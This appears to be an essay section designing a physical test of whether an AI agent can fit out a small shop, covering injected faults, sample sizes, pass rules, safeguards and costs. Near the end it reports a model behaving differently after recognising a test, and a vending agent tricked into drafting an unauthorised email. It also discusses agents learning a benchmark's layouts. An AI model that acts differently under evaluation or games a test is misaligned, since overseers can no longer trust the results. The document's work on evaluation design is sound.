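Suppose testers want to check whether an agent can fit out a small shop in five working days, for no more than $3,000 in goods and labour and without being rescued, in at least 80% of jobs. They build eight rooms of about 4 by 3 metres each in a warehouse, with movable walls so every job has a new layout.

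The agent receives a written brief asking for wall shelves, one shelf fitted into an alcove, a counter and a sign over the door. It can search the web, email suppliers, pay for goods and apply for the sign permit. It also controls a wheeled robot with a camera, a distance sensor and a small arm, and must use it to put forty boxed items on the finished shelves. Two people do the drilling, cutting and heavy lifting, and ask the agent when an instruction is unclear. They can use the tools safely but are deliberately not shop fitters, because an experienced fitter might correct a bad plan without mentioning it.

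Every job includes something a fitter would know but the brief leaves out, such as a plasterboard wall that needs special fixings, a sloping floor or a corner that isn't square. The testers also add up to four problems:

| Problem | What the testers do | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Late goods | Deliver the shelf brackets two days late | Do other work first, or buy brackets elsewhere |
| Wrong measurement | Give the alcove's width as 1,200 mm when it is 1,180 mm | Have someone measure before cutting |
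| Faulty sensor | Make the distance sensor read 2% too long | Check it against a known length |
| Permit delay | Take three working days over the permit instead of one | Apply on the first day and do other work meanwhile |

Four problems that are each present or absent give 16 combinations. Running each combination four times takes 64 jobs, with each problem present in half of them. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a problem that cuts the success rate from 90% to 60%.

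Combining problems also shows how they interact. The faulty sensor measures the 1,180 mm alcove as 1,204 mm, which seems to confirm the wrong figure in the brief. An agent that handles either problem alone may cut the shelf too long when it faces both, unless it asks someone to use a tape measure.

A job passes if the shelves hold a stated load for an hour, the alcove shelf fits, the robot has stocked all forty items, the sign is up with a valid permit, and the agent has stayed within its time and budget. A serious safety violation fails the job, whatever state the shop is in. The inspector doesn't know whether an agent or a person managed the work.

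The agent passes the test if it succeeds on at least 57 of the 64 jobs. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass only 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the rate is above 80%. The test can also fail a good agent, since one with a true success rate of 90% would pass only about 69% of the time.

People manage another 16 jobs, one for each combination, with the same messages, camera pictures and crew. If people often fail too, the controls or the brief probably need changing before anyone attributes the failures to the model.

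Planned crew work counts as part of the job, but anyone who rescues the agent charges $60 an hour, with a 15-minute minimum. If the agent needs rescuing, it fails the test of working alone, but the testers let the job continue because a buyer may be happy with an agent that needs occasional help.

For example, suppose a human manager would spend 12 hours on a job and charge $720. An agent that costs $100 to run and needs three hours of human help at the same hourly rate costs $280. If one job in ten needs $2,000 of repairs, the agent's average cost rises to $480, still less than the manager charges. If three in ten do, the average is $880, and the manager is the better choice unless the manager's own jobs often need repairs too.

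**Stopping rules.** A job ends after five working days or when the money runs out. A safety officer can stop a job at any time, for example if the agent tells someone to drill near a live cable, and a job stopped this way counts as a failure. The whole test ends at the eighth failure, because the agent can no longer reach 57 passes. An agent that succeeds half the time would usually reach eight failures after about 16 jobs. Nobody may stop the test early because the results look good, or add jobs after a near miss, since either would make a lucky pass more likely.

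Everyone who deals with the agent agrees to take part beforehand and gets paid, which would answer Willison's objection to the café. The suppliers know that an agent may send them mistaken orders. Former permit officials apply the city's real rules, so no public office has to spend time on a test. The crew can refuse any instruction without losing pay.

Software blocks messages to anyone who hasn't agreed to receive them. Andon Labs needed a safeguard like this when its vending agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing algorithms, after a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on them. A human reviewer stopped the email.

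### Results that would count as closing each gap

An agent could pass 57 of 64 jobs and still fail the other seven for the same reason. The testers therefore need a separate standard for each gap, set before the first job. A strict standard is that none of the 64 jobs fails because of that gap, which would put the rate of such failures below 5% with 95% confidence.

| Gap | Part to replace when looking for the cause | Result that would count as closing it |
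|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge | An experienced fitter corrects the plan | No shelf or counter is unusable because of something the brief left out |
| Observation | The testers supply true measurements | No job fails because the agent had a wrong belief about the room or the goods, including the 48 jobs with a wrong measurement, a faulty sensor or both |
| Means of action | A person steers the same robot | The robot stocks all forty items in every job without anyone touching it |
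| Institutional friction | A human signatory reads and signs the form the same day | The agent gets every permit in time under its own authority |

*Each result has to hold in all 64 jobs.*

If the law requires a person to sign, the testers can provide someone to sign in every job and report the narrower result that the agent handles everything except the signature. The gap closes only when the office accepts the agent's own application. The standard for means of action is also limited, covering only stocking shelves, because people still do the drilling and lifting.

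Zero failures is a hard standard to meet. An agent that fails 2% of jobs from one cause has only a 27% chance of completing 64 jobs without such a failure. One failure is therefore weak evidence that the gap is still wide, so testers should report the number of failures along with the verdict.

Testers also need a fair way to tell why a job failed. Repeating it once with true measurements proves little, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would probably pass a second attempt with nothing changed. It is better to repeat the job five times unchanged and five times with one part replaced. If the agent passes one of five runs with its original sensor and all five with true measurements, the sensor is the likely cause. Most of these repeats would have to be run in simulation, since ten real ones could cost as much as the goods for ten shops.

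### Expense, training on the test and models that recognize it

If each job costs $3,000 in goods, wages and inspection, the agent's 64 jobs and the people's 16 come to $240,000. With eight rooms, the jobs take ten weeks, and newer models may come out in the meantime. The supplier has to keep the tested version available, or the buyer will have results for a model it can no longer use. Simulation can weed out weak agents before anyone pays for real rooms, and the stopping rule limits the cost of testing the others.

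A small business can't spend that much, but it can test a narrower claim, such as whether an agent asks for an alcove to be measured when planning a shelf. Sixty trials would need only sixty different briefs and someone to read the answers. They wouldn't show whether the finished shelf fits.

Training on the test is hard to rule out. Yang and colleagues criticize LIBERO, a popular robot benchmark, because robots are often trained and tested in nearly identical scenes. There is a similar risk in delivery work now that *DeliveryGym* (2026) lets agents train by reinforcement learning in a courier simulation with deadlines, traffic, food that spoils and 13 fixed city maps. This training may well make them better couriers, but they could also score high on those maps because they have learned the maps.

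Keeping the tasks secret helps only until the first run, because the developer receives every brief sent to a model on its servers. The testers should have a contract that bars the developer from training on those briefs, and should build new layouts for each round. They can also include a few old layouts. If an agent does much better on those than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the test.

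A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending simulation. It could easily recognize the shop test, since late brackets, a wrong measurement, a faulty sensor and a slow permit in one week look suspicious. Real shops don't fully solve this problem. Andon Labs says that customers at AI companies often try to trick its agents several times a day. These attempts give the company plenty of safety testing but make the shops less realistic. Andon Labs may move to less hostile places if models become aware of their unusual situation.

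The testers can make the problems less conspicuous by using ordinary amounts of delay and error and keeping the word "test" out of the brief. A stronger check is to keep scoring the agent after it starts paid work, with the same inspection and log of human help. If it passes 60 of 64 test jobs but only 40 of its first 64 paid ones, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The agent may have recognized the test, or the real shops may have been harder. The testers can start to separate these explanations by rebuilding, in the warehouse, some of the shops where the agent failed.
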